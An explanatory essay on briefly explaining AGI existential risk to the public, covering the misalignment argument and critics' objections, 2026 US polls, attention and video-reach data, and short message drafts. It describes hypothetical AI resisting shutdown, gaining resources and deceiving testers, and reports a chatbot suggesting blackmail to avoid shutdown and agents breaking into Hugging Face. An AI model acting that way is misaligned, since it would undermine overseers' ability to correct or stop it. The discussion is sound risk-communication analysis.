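# Explaining the risk from artificial general intelligence briefly to a lay audience: framing, anger and what lasts

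## What has to be explained, and what do people already believe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some definitions are based on how many paid jobs a system could do and others on how wide a range of tasks it can learn, so people can watch the same system work and disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

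Some AI researchers, including people who run the companies that build these systems, think that AI of this kind could escape human control. Most of their argument depends on two more terms. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings or awareness; a chess program has the goal of winning. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. It would therefore also be an existential catastrophe if people lived on comfortably but no longer decided anything that matters.

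People explaining the danger to a stranger often have a minute or less, so they have to choose what to leave out. That choice depends on the full argument and on what the stranger already believes.

### The argument in five steps

Critics have an answer to each step. Most of the answers below come from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. All four are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, and they wrote it after prominent figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023.

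1. Companies aim to build systems more capable than people, and several say so openly. Richards and colleagues object that intelligence takes many forms, so that "superintelligence" may not name anything definite. The objection hurts the word more than the worry, since a system would not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. Planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

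2. Developers train these systems and do not design them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its output scores well. The makers can watch how the result behaves, but they can read its inner workings only in part, and so they cannot fully check what it pursues. Against this, engineers find and repair faults in plenty of things they do not fully understand, and a great deal of AI research already goes into fixing flawed systems. Much hangs on whether tests can catch a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

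3. A system with the wrong goal has reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hardly any is reachable after a shutdown. No malice comes into it. The critics reply that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that a clever system would look after its suppliers. They grant that this protection could lapse if everything from mining to cable-laying ran without human workers.

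4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed. It might copy itself, deceive people or pay them to work for it. Richards and colleagues answer that the physical world is slow and that data centers do not build themselves. Each stage on the way to a fully automated economy, or to autonomous weapons of mass destruction, would give people a checkpoint at which to step in. That is a prediction about people as much as about machines, because a checkpoint helps only if somebody notices it and acts.

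5. The result could be loss of control or extinction. The critics call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They compare the case for making it a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. In their view the priority would also draw money and attention away from surveillance, disinformation and harm to workers.

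The last objection concerns how the risk should rank, and a person could accept it along with much of the argument. Doubts about each step also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives each of five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. This listener could say "I agree with all of that" and still think the conclusion is probably false, while someone else may find a one-in-three chance of such an outcome intolerable.

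### Frames, and what a message can achieve

No one can cover all of this, including the objections, in a minute, so the speaker has to choose what to put first. The aspect of an issue that a message leads with is its frame, and it suggests what the problem is and who should act. Two messages based on the same five steps can have different frames. One that opens with companies racing each other suggests that the problem is recklessness and that governments should restrain it. One that opens with the difficulty of checking what a trained system pursues suggests an unsolved engineering problem, and the listener may conclude that engineers have it under control.

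Whether a frame works depends on what the speaker wants from it. A message can win attention or raise concern, which is what most polls measure. It can also produce understanding, so that listeners could give the reason for the worry in their own words a week later. It can win support for a policy, or lead to action such as a call to a legislator or a changed vote. Researchers measure these outcomes in different ways, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

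Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. A person can understand the five steps and still think misuse is the bigger danger, so the 52% are not all confused. But a campaigner can't conclude from the 73% that the public has absorbed the argument about misalignment, because many of those people may be afraid of something else.

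### What Americans think in 2026

The polls below are all from the United States, and opinion elsewhere may differ. They record how people answer a pollster's questions, but none of them tests the effect of a message.

Americans' concern about AI rose between 2021 and 2023 and has barely changed overall since. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults in June were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 52% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) similarly reports that 39% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as in 2023 (40%).

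Published figures on extinction vary widely. Besides Quinnipiac's 73%, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans see a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% see a high risk of human extinction, 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 65% see a high risk of many jobs disappearing. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 people that ended on June 3, found that 27% of registered voters call extinction from AI likely.

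Timing may explain a little of this. The autumn polls followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and a month of public warnings from industry leaders. Wording probably explains much more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say both that they are concerned and that they think it unlikely. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, noted that when people are asked how concerned they are, they could take the question to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all.

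Answers about likelihood also deserve some suspicion. In another 2023 survey, YouGov found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. When Rethink Priorities had people pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% nuclear war. When it asked about extinction from AI within a given period, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The difference between YouGov's 44% and The Argument's 27% shouldn't be read as a decline, since both the questions and the populations differ.

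YouGov's own comparison over time, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, gives a fairer view of the trend. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. In the ABC survey, more Democrats (40%) than Republicans (24%) also saw a high risk of extinction. A study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and its demographic model explained just 8% of the variation between people. These results could all be true, because that study combined sixteen different worries about AI, and extinction may divide people more than the rest do. Still, a speaker in late 2026 should not assume that left and right are equally worried about extinction.

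Support for rules is broader still. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every other policy they were offered. The institute is an advocacy group with a stake in that result, but Quinnipiac has no such stake and found much the same.

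Support for a halt depends heavily on which other options a survey offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A good part of the support for a pause seems to come from people who want caution in general and choose a milder option when they have one. Small changes in wording also affect the results. In 2023 YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor of a pause, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities found 51% after it toned down the mention of the leaders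 who had called for one and added a short note on those who disagreed. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers on such a new topic might be "pseudo-opinions", views that people form on the spot when asked.

### High concern, low rank

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. AI ranks very low. In Gallup's regular *Most Important Problem* survey, Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words. The results have no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% or less in every month from April to October 2026. In October, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. Some people who worry about AI may be counted in other categories, such as jobs, but there are too few of them to change the results much.

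The Argument's poll is the most useful single case because it put both measures to the same people. Of the voters it reached, 27% called extinction from AI likely, 6% placed AI among their top two issues, and 25% did the first but not the second. So more than nine in ten of those who think extinction likely rank at least two other issues above AI. Only about 2% of voters did both, which is about a third of those who placed AI in their top two. Most voters for whom AI is a leading issue apparently have some other reason. (The 2% is a difference between rounded figures, so these proportions are rough.) The poll's headline, that the quarter "don't care", goes too far, since a person can care a good deal about their third most important issue.

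Part of the gap would appear for any issue, because people can say they are concerned about everything but have to choose when asked to rank issues. Inflation shows the same drop. *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 66% called inflation a very big problem in April, whereas 17% named the cost of living to Gallup unprompted in October. But competition between issues cannot explain all of the drop for AI, from 38% "very concerned" about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll to 1% at most.

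People more readily see AI as a danger to the country than to themselves. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% rated generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. The pattern is even clearer for jobs. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in one year. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said of a similar result in March, which TechSpot reported, that people more readily predict a tougher labor market than picture themselves losing out in it. If people have trouble picturing the loss of their own job, even though people lose jobs every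 day, they presumably also have trouble picturing extinction, which no one has ever seen.

Immediacy is a related explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from outside AI. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reported that 46% of voters put inflation among their top three issues in October, while 13% put the national debt and government spending there, in a year when the government ran a $2 trillion deficit. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told him that everyone feels rising prices, whereas debt is abstract and absent from daily life. AI extinction is more abstract than the debt. Consistent with this, in Rethink Priorities' 2023 data, everyday worry was more strongly correlated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine, and that people may dwell more on troubles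 they feel able to do something about. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are guesses about a correlation.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expects opinion to shift quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. He compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, when earlier polls had given little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will raise the issue's rank. If so, the crisis will have to be bigger than those of summer 2026, because Gallup's technology category was no higher in October than in the spring, even after the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings.

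## How much attention can a brief message count on, and whom does the audience believe?

Someone who is far less concerned about AI than about the cost of living isn't waiting for a stranger to explain misalignment, so a speaker has to judge how long that person will listen. According to King's College London, half of the British public believe that adults today have an attention span of only eight seconds. Speakers who believe this too may cut so much from an argument that listeners can't understand it.

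A Microsoft marketing report (2015) popularized the claim that the average human attention span fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to 8 seconds in 2013, compared with 9 seconds for a goldfish. It gave its source as "Statistic brain", a company that published figures on its website and listed the US National Library of Medicine and the Associated Press among its own sources. When McGinty (2017) checked with both for *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?*, a senior researcher at the library could find no trace of the numbers, and the news agency couldn't locate any such article. Statistic Brain did not reply. Microsoft had also surveyed 2,000 Canadians and studied the brain activity of 112 people, but Maybin (2017), in the BBC's *Busting the attention span myth*, pointed out that the 8-second figure did not come from that work. Siliman (2025), in *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention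 Span*, also traced the claim and found no research behind it. Goldfish do have a memory, which is why scientists use them to study it.

The belief that attention spans have shrunk affects what people make. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span* reports that the novelist Elif Shafak asked why TED talks were getting shorter and was told that "the world's average attention span has shrunk."

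### What the studies of screen switching measured

The worry that attention spans are shrinking has research behind it, most of it from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who has tracked office workers' computer use since 2003. In an interview with Cara Capuano for the university's podcast, Mark said that people in her first study stayed on a screen for about two and a half minutes before switching. By 2012 the average was 75 seconds, and in recent years it has been 47 seconds. Half of the recent stays lasted 40 seconds or less. Two other researchers got averages of 44 and 50 seconds, so the recent figure looks solid.

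That figure measures switching between screens, though, so opening a new browser tab counts, as does moving from a document to an e-mail about it. When Mark grouped the screens by project, people stayed with one project for about ten and a half minutes, which is ample time for a one-minute message. Some of the fall may also come from better instruments. Researchers at first followed workers around the office, but later used software that logged every screen and probably caught quick glances a human observer would miss.

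Mark told National Geographic that her measure doesn't capture how long people can focus under ideal conditions. Laboratory tests come closer to measuring that. In the d2 test, for example, people search rows of letters for every d with two dashes, a task so dull that finishing it takes concentration. Scientific American describes a 2024 analysis of d2 scores from more than 21,000 people in 32 countries, collected between 1990 and 2021. Children's scores had not changed, and adults' had, if anything, improved slightly. Edward Vogel, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who had tested college students for twenty years, told McGinty that their results were remarkably stable.

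People can apparently concentrate about as well as they could a generation ago, but they now have more tempting things to switch to. Mark found that her subjects interrupted themselves about as often as anything outside interrupted them. A speaker therefore needs a message that people would rather hear than the alternatives, not just a shorter one to suit a weaker ability to concentrate. Shortening the message may help, but it may also remove the one thing that would have kept them listening.

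The situation matters as much as the person. Gemma Briggs, a psychologist who studies distracted drivers, told Maybin that an "average attention span" means very little because attention depends on the task. Mark calls attention "focused" when a person is absorbed in something that takes effort, such as a difficult article, and "rote" when they are absorbed without effort, as in a simple phone game. Someone scrolling through videos is probably giving rote attention. Following even a shortened version of the five-step argument requires focused attention, so a minute of conversation across a table is worth more than a minute in a feed.

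Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, practiced on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He told them he was an AI researcher and then said, "I think we might all die." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he found that they swore and asked to hear more. His account suggests that strangers will give the subject more than eight seconds when a person in front of them seems to mean it. But it is one man's recollection, and an Uber driver can't leave a conversation as easily as someone online can scroll past a post.

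### Why view counts mislead

Online attention is usually measured in views, so a viewer who leaves almost at once counts the same as one who stays to the end. A one-minute clip with a million views has ten times the views of a 45-minute video with 100,000. But if people watch 40% of each on average, the clip gets 400,000 minutes of viewing (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.4) and the video gets 1.8 million (100,000 × 45 × 0.4). That is an average of 24 seconds per view for the clip and 18 minutes for the video.

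Assuming equal rates favors the long video, because people tend to finish less of a longer one. If its rate were 12%, its total would fall to 540,000 viewer-minutes, nearly level with the clip's. The clip still reached ten times as many people, if each view was a different person. So viewer-minutes measure attention better than views do, but they don't show which video did more good.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to settle it with money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much attention each dollar buys when creators make YouTube videos about AI risk. (GiveWell is an organization that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.) For each channel they calculated:

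Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa stands for the audience, with 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher values for people with more influence or useful skills. Qf measures how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a veteran AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants the audience to hear. They divided the result by the channel's costs, counting the makers' unpaid time at market rates and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. They assumed people watched 33% of each video where creators did not send viewing data.

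Good channels yielded an estimated 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys an estimated 8 minutes, though the Super Bowl figure rises to about 24 if American viewers count triple. Paying people the average world wage to sit and watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

That comparison slightly favors the channels, because their minutes are weighted for quality and most of the others aren't. But the weights can't explain all of the gap. Mox, a San Francisco co-working space, used an unweighted 120 viewer-minutes per dollar when it proposed a paid fellowship for twenty video makers, and that is still about fifteen times what advertising buys. A more serious problem is that these are averages for channels that had already found an audience. Abramovitch acknowledged that a donor needs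 to know what the next dollar would do, and that dollar may well go to a channel that nobody watches.

Critics mostly disputed the estimate's inputs and its unit of measurement. Miles wrote that the estimate assumed over three times the funding he had received and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. By his count, it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the cost figure was probably meant to include years of unpaid work, which would answer part of the complaint. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips of AI interviews on TikTok, said the figure for his viewing time was too low by a factor of ten. Even using Abramovitch's higher figure for his costs, he calculated 160 raw minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the estimate. He also thought 33% was far too high for the share of a podcast that people watch, because they watched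 only 12% of his own most popular ones.

Michael Dickens objected to counting minutes at all, arguing that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last acted on a video under a minute long. Another commenter responded that hardly anybody acts on a 30-minute video either, and that a short clip is useful because it makes the idea familiar and leads the platform to suggest more videos about it.

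Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, proposed advertising prices as a neutral measure. He said advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video because the makers of short clips have little influence over their audiences. This is decent evidence about selling products but weaker evidence about introducing an idea, since an advertiser wants a purchase and a speaker with one minute may only want the listener to take the next article about AI seriously. The participants also had a stake in the answer, since Spartz makes long videos and Trazzi was defending short ones. Abramovitch remarked that creators generally wanted the analysis done in whatever way gave them better numbers.

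Dickens is probably right about the first minute, at least for a brief explanation. Someone who has never heard the argument has more to gain from one minute than a regular podcast listener has from one more. The errors Miles and Trazzi described are so large that the ranking of individual channels means little, but they may not overturn the broader conclusion that a creator with a willing audience provides far more attention per dollar than an advertisement does.

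Trazzi's most-watched TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, but only 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point. Most of those who got that far watched to the end, and about 11,000 people went on to follow the account. Because so few viewers reach the second half, a message like this needs to make its point early.

### Watching and remembering

None of these figures measures memory. A viewer who leaves after twenty seconds but remembers the key sentence has retained more than one who watches the whole video and remembers only that it was about robots. The dispute over long and short videos is largely about which of them viewers remember more from, yet both sides argued from watch time, advertising prices and personal experience.

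A fair experiment would give two groups the same argument, one in a minute and the other in twenty, and ask everyone a week later to explain the worry in their own words. It would also have to separate the effect of length from the effect of setting, because people may remember less of a one-minute video seen among unrelated clips in a feed than of the same video watched on its own. Scientific American reports that people who often use several streams of media at once do worse at filtering out irrelevant information and also differ on tests of working memory. But easily distracted people may be drawn to using media this way, and a laboratory test of filtering doesn't measure what anyone remembers from a video about AI.

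### Paying for someone else's audience

Groups that warn about AI now mostly seek out audiences instead of waiting to be found. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Most of those viewers presumably came for the creator or the show rather than to hear about AI.

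Advocates' recruiting of online creators grew quickly in 2026. They approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI on TikTok. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work counted toward that share, as did videos about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month.

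Creators reach people whom the usual speakers would not. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, was born in Kenya and lived most of her adult life in London. She says about 70% of her TikTok audience are women, many of them in Africa or the African diaspora, and she talks about AI mainly through work and jobs. Her viewers may well trust her more on that subject than they would an AI researcher from San Francisco, but her description of her audience isn't enough to establish this.

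The pressure to win views also changes the message. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. He based the new word on a detail deep in the research paper. This wasn't a controlled test, so other things may have helped the video. But many people who saw only the title will have come away thinking of a murder, and they may feel misled if they read what the experiment involved.

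Opponents also have the money to buy audiences this way. Super PACs (American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump already call the people behind these warnings "doomers". If both sides pay creators, viewers will have reason to wonder whether anyone who suddenly takes up AI was paid to do so. A creator who discloses a sponsor may lose a little trust immediately, but viewers who find out later could feel cheated. Hank Green, the science educator behind SciShow, keeps sponsored and unsponsored work on AI visibly separate. ControlAI paid for a spot on his science channel, while the interviews about AI on his personal channel had no sponsor and included critics of the industry's hype as well as a co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

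### Who is believed

The most direct evidence on trust predates this recruiting. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed 500 adults for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival. In each of ten surveys, 50 people answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and answered again. They generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels and preferred scholarly articles for learning more. People who say they prefer scholarly articles don't necessarily read any, so this answer may be better evidence of what they respect than of what would reach them.

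Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw the material. About 40% became more aware of the risk by the study's other measure, which counted anyone who moved AI up a list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list. Both results deserve caution because there was no comparison group that read about something else, and people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can easily guess what answer the researchers are looking for. The second measure also treated a drop in AI's ranking as no effect, so random changes in people's answers could raise the total but never lower it.

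Videos raised the estimates by nearly five points more than articles did, even though people have a low opinion of YouTube. The videos featured warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, while the articles came from Salon, Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, so the study can't show whether the difference came from the format or the famous speakers.

The Observatory has since reported a figure that accounts for forgetting. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, its founder wrote that an average of 22% of people tested had changed their minds about the risk and stayed that way. He applied this rate to the readers of the group's articles in outlets such as *Time* and arrived at 1.8 million people. This second number is much less reliable because he based it mostly on circulation, and subscribers may skip an article that survey participants have agreed to read. He acknowledged that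 it might be too high.

To find out whom people believe, researchers would have to test the same message with different speakers. Listeners may respond differently to each. The head of an AI company knows the technology but profits from it, so listeners could take his warning as honest or as advertising; in one message test, warnings from company heads did not persuade conservatives. A former employee such as Ladish has inside knowledge and has left the company, though he now leads an organization devoted to the danger. Scientists may carry more authority than either, but they disagree with each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. A speaker who says "scientists are worried" should be ready for listeners who have heard other scientists say the opposite.

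A paid creator may not believe the warning. Green told the newspaper that he is a very optimistic person who takes all the views on AI seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI's sponsorship of his show got 1.8 million views, but viewers who listen to the warning because they trust Green have the same reason to listen to his doubts.

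## What can be left out without making the explanation false?

A short version of an argument always leaves something out, and listeners fill the gap with what they already believe. The omission does no harm if they guess roughly right, but if the obvious guess is wrong, a message can mislead people even though every word in it is true. With AI, the likely wrong guesses are that a dangerous system must hate people, that it must be conscious, or that the danger is someone using it to do harm. Misuse is a real danger, but it differs from the danger of AI that nobody controls, and it calls for different remedies.

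### Twenty-two words

The best-known short warning about AI, published on May 30, 2023, reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

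The sentence contains only the last of the argument's five steps, extinction, and adds a claim about how the risk should rank. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the sentence doesn't mention what the risks are, how severe they are, what might reduce them or who should do the work. The center, a nonprofit, kept it brief to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger and the remedies, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message."

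That is a sensible way to collect signatures, but it makes the sentence's credibility depend on who signed it. Readers who trust the signatories learn that the danger is serious but not why, so they can't explain it to a friend.

Most Americans agreed with it anyway. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two other results for the same sentence: 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

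Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. Many of these people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% against 28%). Of all those who disagreed, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

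The word "alongside" causes part of the trouble, because it could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs to the same broad class of dangers, or just that it deserves a place on the list. Someone who rejects the first meaning might accept the last, and Rethink Priorities noted that people who disliked the comparison might still support action on AI. The comparison also helps, since without it a reader might think the warning was about lost jobs. Two readers who commented on the report, neither with any data, disagreed about adding climate change to the list. One wanted it added, and the other expected that to annoy people on the right, who would dislike the mention, and people on the left, who would think it belittled the climate.

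At most about one objector in seven gave a reason to do with how AI works. About 9% said that it would stay under human control, and 5% said that it couldn't do harm, typically because it isn't sentient. Two people mentioned that it has no body. A better account of how AI works would therefore not have answered most objectors. But they were responding to a statement about priorities, which people tend to answer by talking about priorities, so misunderstandings about how AI works may be more common than these figures suggest. Rethink Priorities also warned that people don't always know their real reasons.

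The replies are still a good guide to what people assume where the statement leaves something out. One respondent thought AI unlikely to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". Another wrote that it "will only do as programed." A third admitted not fully understanding AI and asked why the computer couldn't just be shut off, which is a very good question that the statement doesn't answer.

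### The five steps in 150, 50 and 15 words

About 150 words take a minute to say aloud. All five steps fit:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work. Engineers train such a system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in tests, but they understand only part of the result, so they can't be sure what it is aiming at. A system with the wrong aim could be dangerous without hating anyone or feeling anything. Whatever its aim, more money and computers would help it, and being switched off would stop it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it is better than we are at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, it might succeed. People could then lose control of their future for good, or die out. Some researchers think this is very unlikely, but others, including people who build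 these systems, take it seriously.

The brief explanation leaves out the critics' answers to each step and replaces them with one sentence at the end. If the speaker cuts that sentence to save time, listeners will probably assume, wrongly, that the experts agree.

The phrase "doesn't need to hate anyone or feel anything" is meant for listeners who think a machine without emotions has no reason to take over. The next sentence gives the AI a reason other than hatred. If a speaker keeps the phrase but drops that reason, listeners are left wondering why the AI would do anything at all.

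At 50 words, something has to give:

> Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people, but they can't fully check what its goals are. An AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop us from switching it off, even if it didn't hate us or feel anything. It might succeed, and humanity could lose control for good.

This version leaves out training, the second step. The speaker still claims that the makers can't fully check the system's aim but no longer explains why. Most people think of software as a list of instructions that somebody typed, so they will conclude that a careless programmer typed the wrong goal and that a careful one could fix it. Adding six words helps: "but they *train it, not program it, and* can't fully check what it is aiming at." The listener still won't know what training is, but will know that the usual picture of software doesn't apply.

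The 50-word version also leaves out how the system could succeed, and anyone who pictures a computer in a locked room will find it hard to believe that it could. This is less serious than letting listeners assume that someone programmed the wrong goal, because those listeners think they have understood. Someone who wonders how a machine without hands could do any harm knows that something is missing and can ask about it.

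In 15 words the speaker can make a claim but can't give a reason for it. A first attempt might be:

> Companies are trying to build AI smarter than people, and it could become extremely dangerous.

Every word of that is defensible, and it will mislead a lot of people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, so many listeners will take "dangerous" to mean dangerous in the wrong hands. Changing the ending prevents this without adding a word:

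> Companies are trying to build AI smarter than people, and perhaps nobody could control it.

"Nobody" rules out a villain, because a villain would be somebody in control, and "perhaps" avoids overstating the claim. Saying that the AI "could escape" would bring back the idea of a conscious machine, though it sounds livelier, because "escape" suggests a prisoner who longs to be free.

This 15-word sentence leaves out the steps about training and resisting shutdown, and it doesn't mention extinction. Someone who hears only this sentence can repeat the worry but can't defend it when asked why nobody would pull the plug. It works best as an opening, with the speaker ready to answer that question.

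The short version in the Center for AI Safety's guide *How to discuss AI Risks* is that many experts believe AI far smarter than humans is coming soon, and there is a good chance that people won't be able to control it. The guide's wording takes 36 words and has the same two parts as the 15-word sentence. Most of the extra words go on "many experts", "soon" and "a good chance". A sceptic would dispute each of these, and none of them gives a reason. The guide is right to avoid jargon, and its suggestion of replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control" loses nothing. But for a listener who already half believes the conclusion, the extra words would be better used to explain why control might fail.

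### Asking the listener to say it back

The speaker can't see which gaps a listener has filled or how. The simplest way to find out is to ask, "How would you put that to a friend?" People keep the simple meaning of a message longer than its wording, so the test is whether the reason survives in the listener's own words. Each wrong answer points to a particular omission:

| The listener says | What they are missing | A one-sentence repair |
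|---|---|---|
| "So it turns evil, like in the films." | Why it would resist being switched off | "It only has to be after something it can't get while it's off." |
| "So we have to keep it away from criminals." | That good intentions may not be enough | "The worry is the same if only decent people ever use it." |
| "So they should program it better." | Training | "They don't write it, they train it, and they can't read most of the result." |
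| "But it's stuck in a computer." | How it could act | "It could pay people or talk them into things." |
| "So the scientists say we're all going to die." | The disagreement | "Some do think so, and others think it's very unlikely." |

A listener who says "I understand it, I just don't think they'd ever let it get that far" has understood the explanation. That listener disagrees about whether people would notice and act in time, a point the two sides really do dispute.

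Asking "Does that make sense?" is much less useful, because a yes is weak evidence that the listener has understood. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research project AI Impacts asked several hundred Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed each of them one short argument, and asked again. It also asked whether they understood the argument and how compelling they found it on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers were often inconsistent. One person rated an argument 4 for how compelling it was but cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which was presented as being about a threat to humanity but only described how AI might contribute to music production. People rated it the third most compelling.

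### What comes along with an analogy

An analogy can carry a whole step in a few words, but listeners also take in the parts that don't fit.

People who build a highway over an anthill destroy it because it is in the way, not because they hate ants. No other common comparison so quickly clears up the misunderstanding that AI would have to hate people to harm them, and this one requires no technical knowledge. Its weakness is that the ants had no part in making the builders. A sceptic will answer that people design AI, choose what it learns and can test it before giving it control of anything dangerous. The speaker then has to explain why training might still give a system the wrong aim, which the comparison doesn't help with. It also makes the outcome look settled, because the ants have no way to stop the builders.

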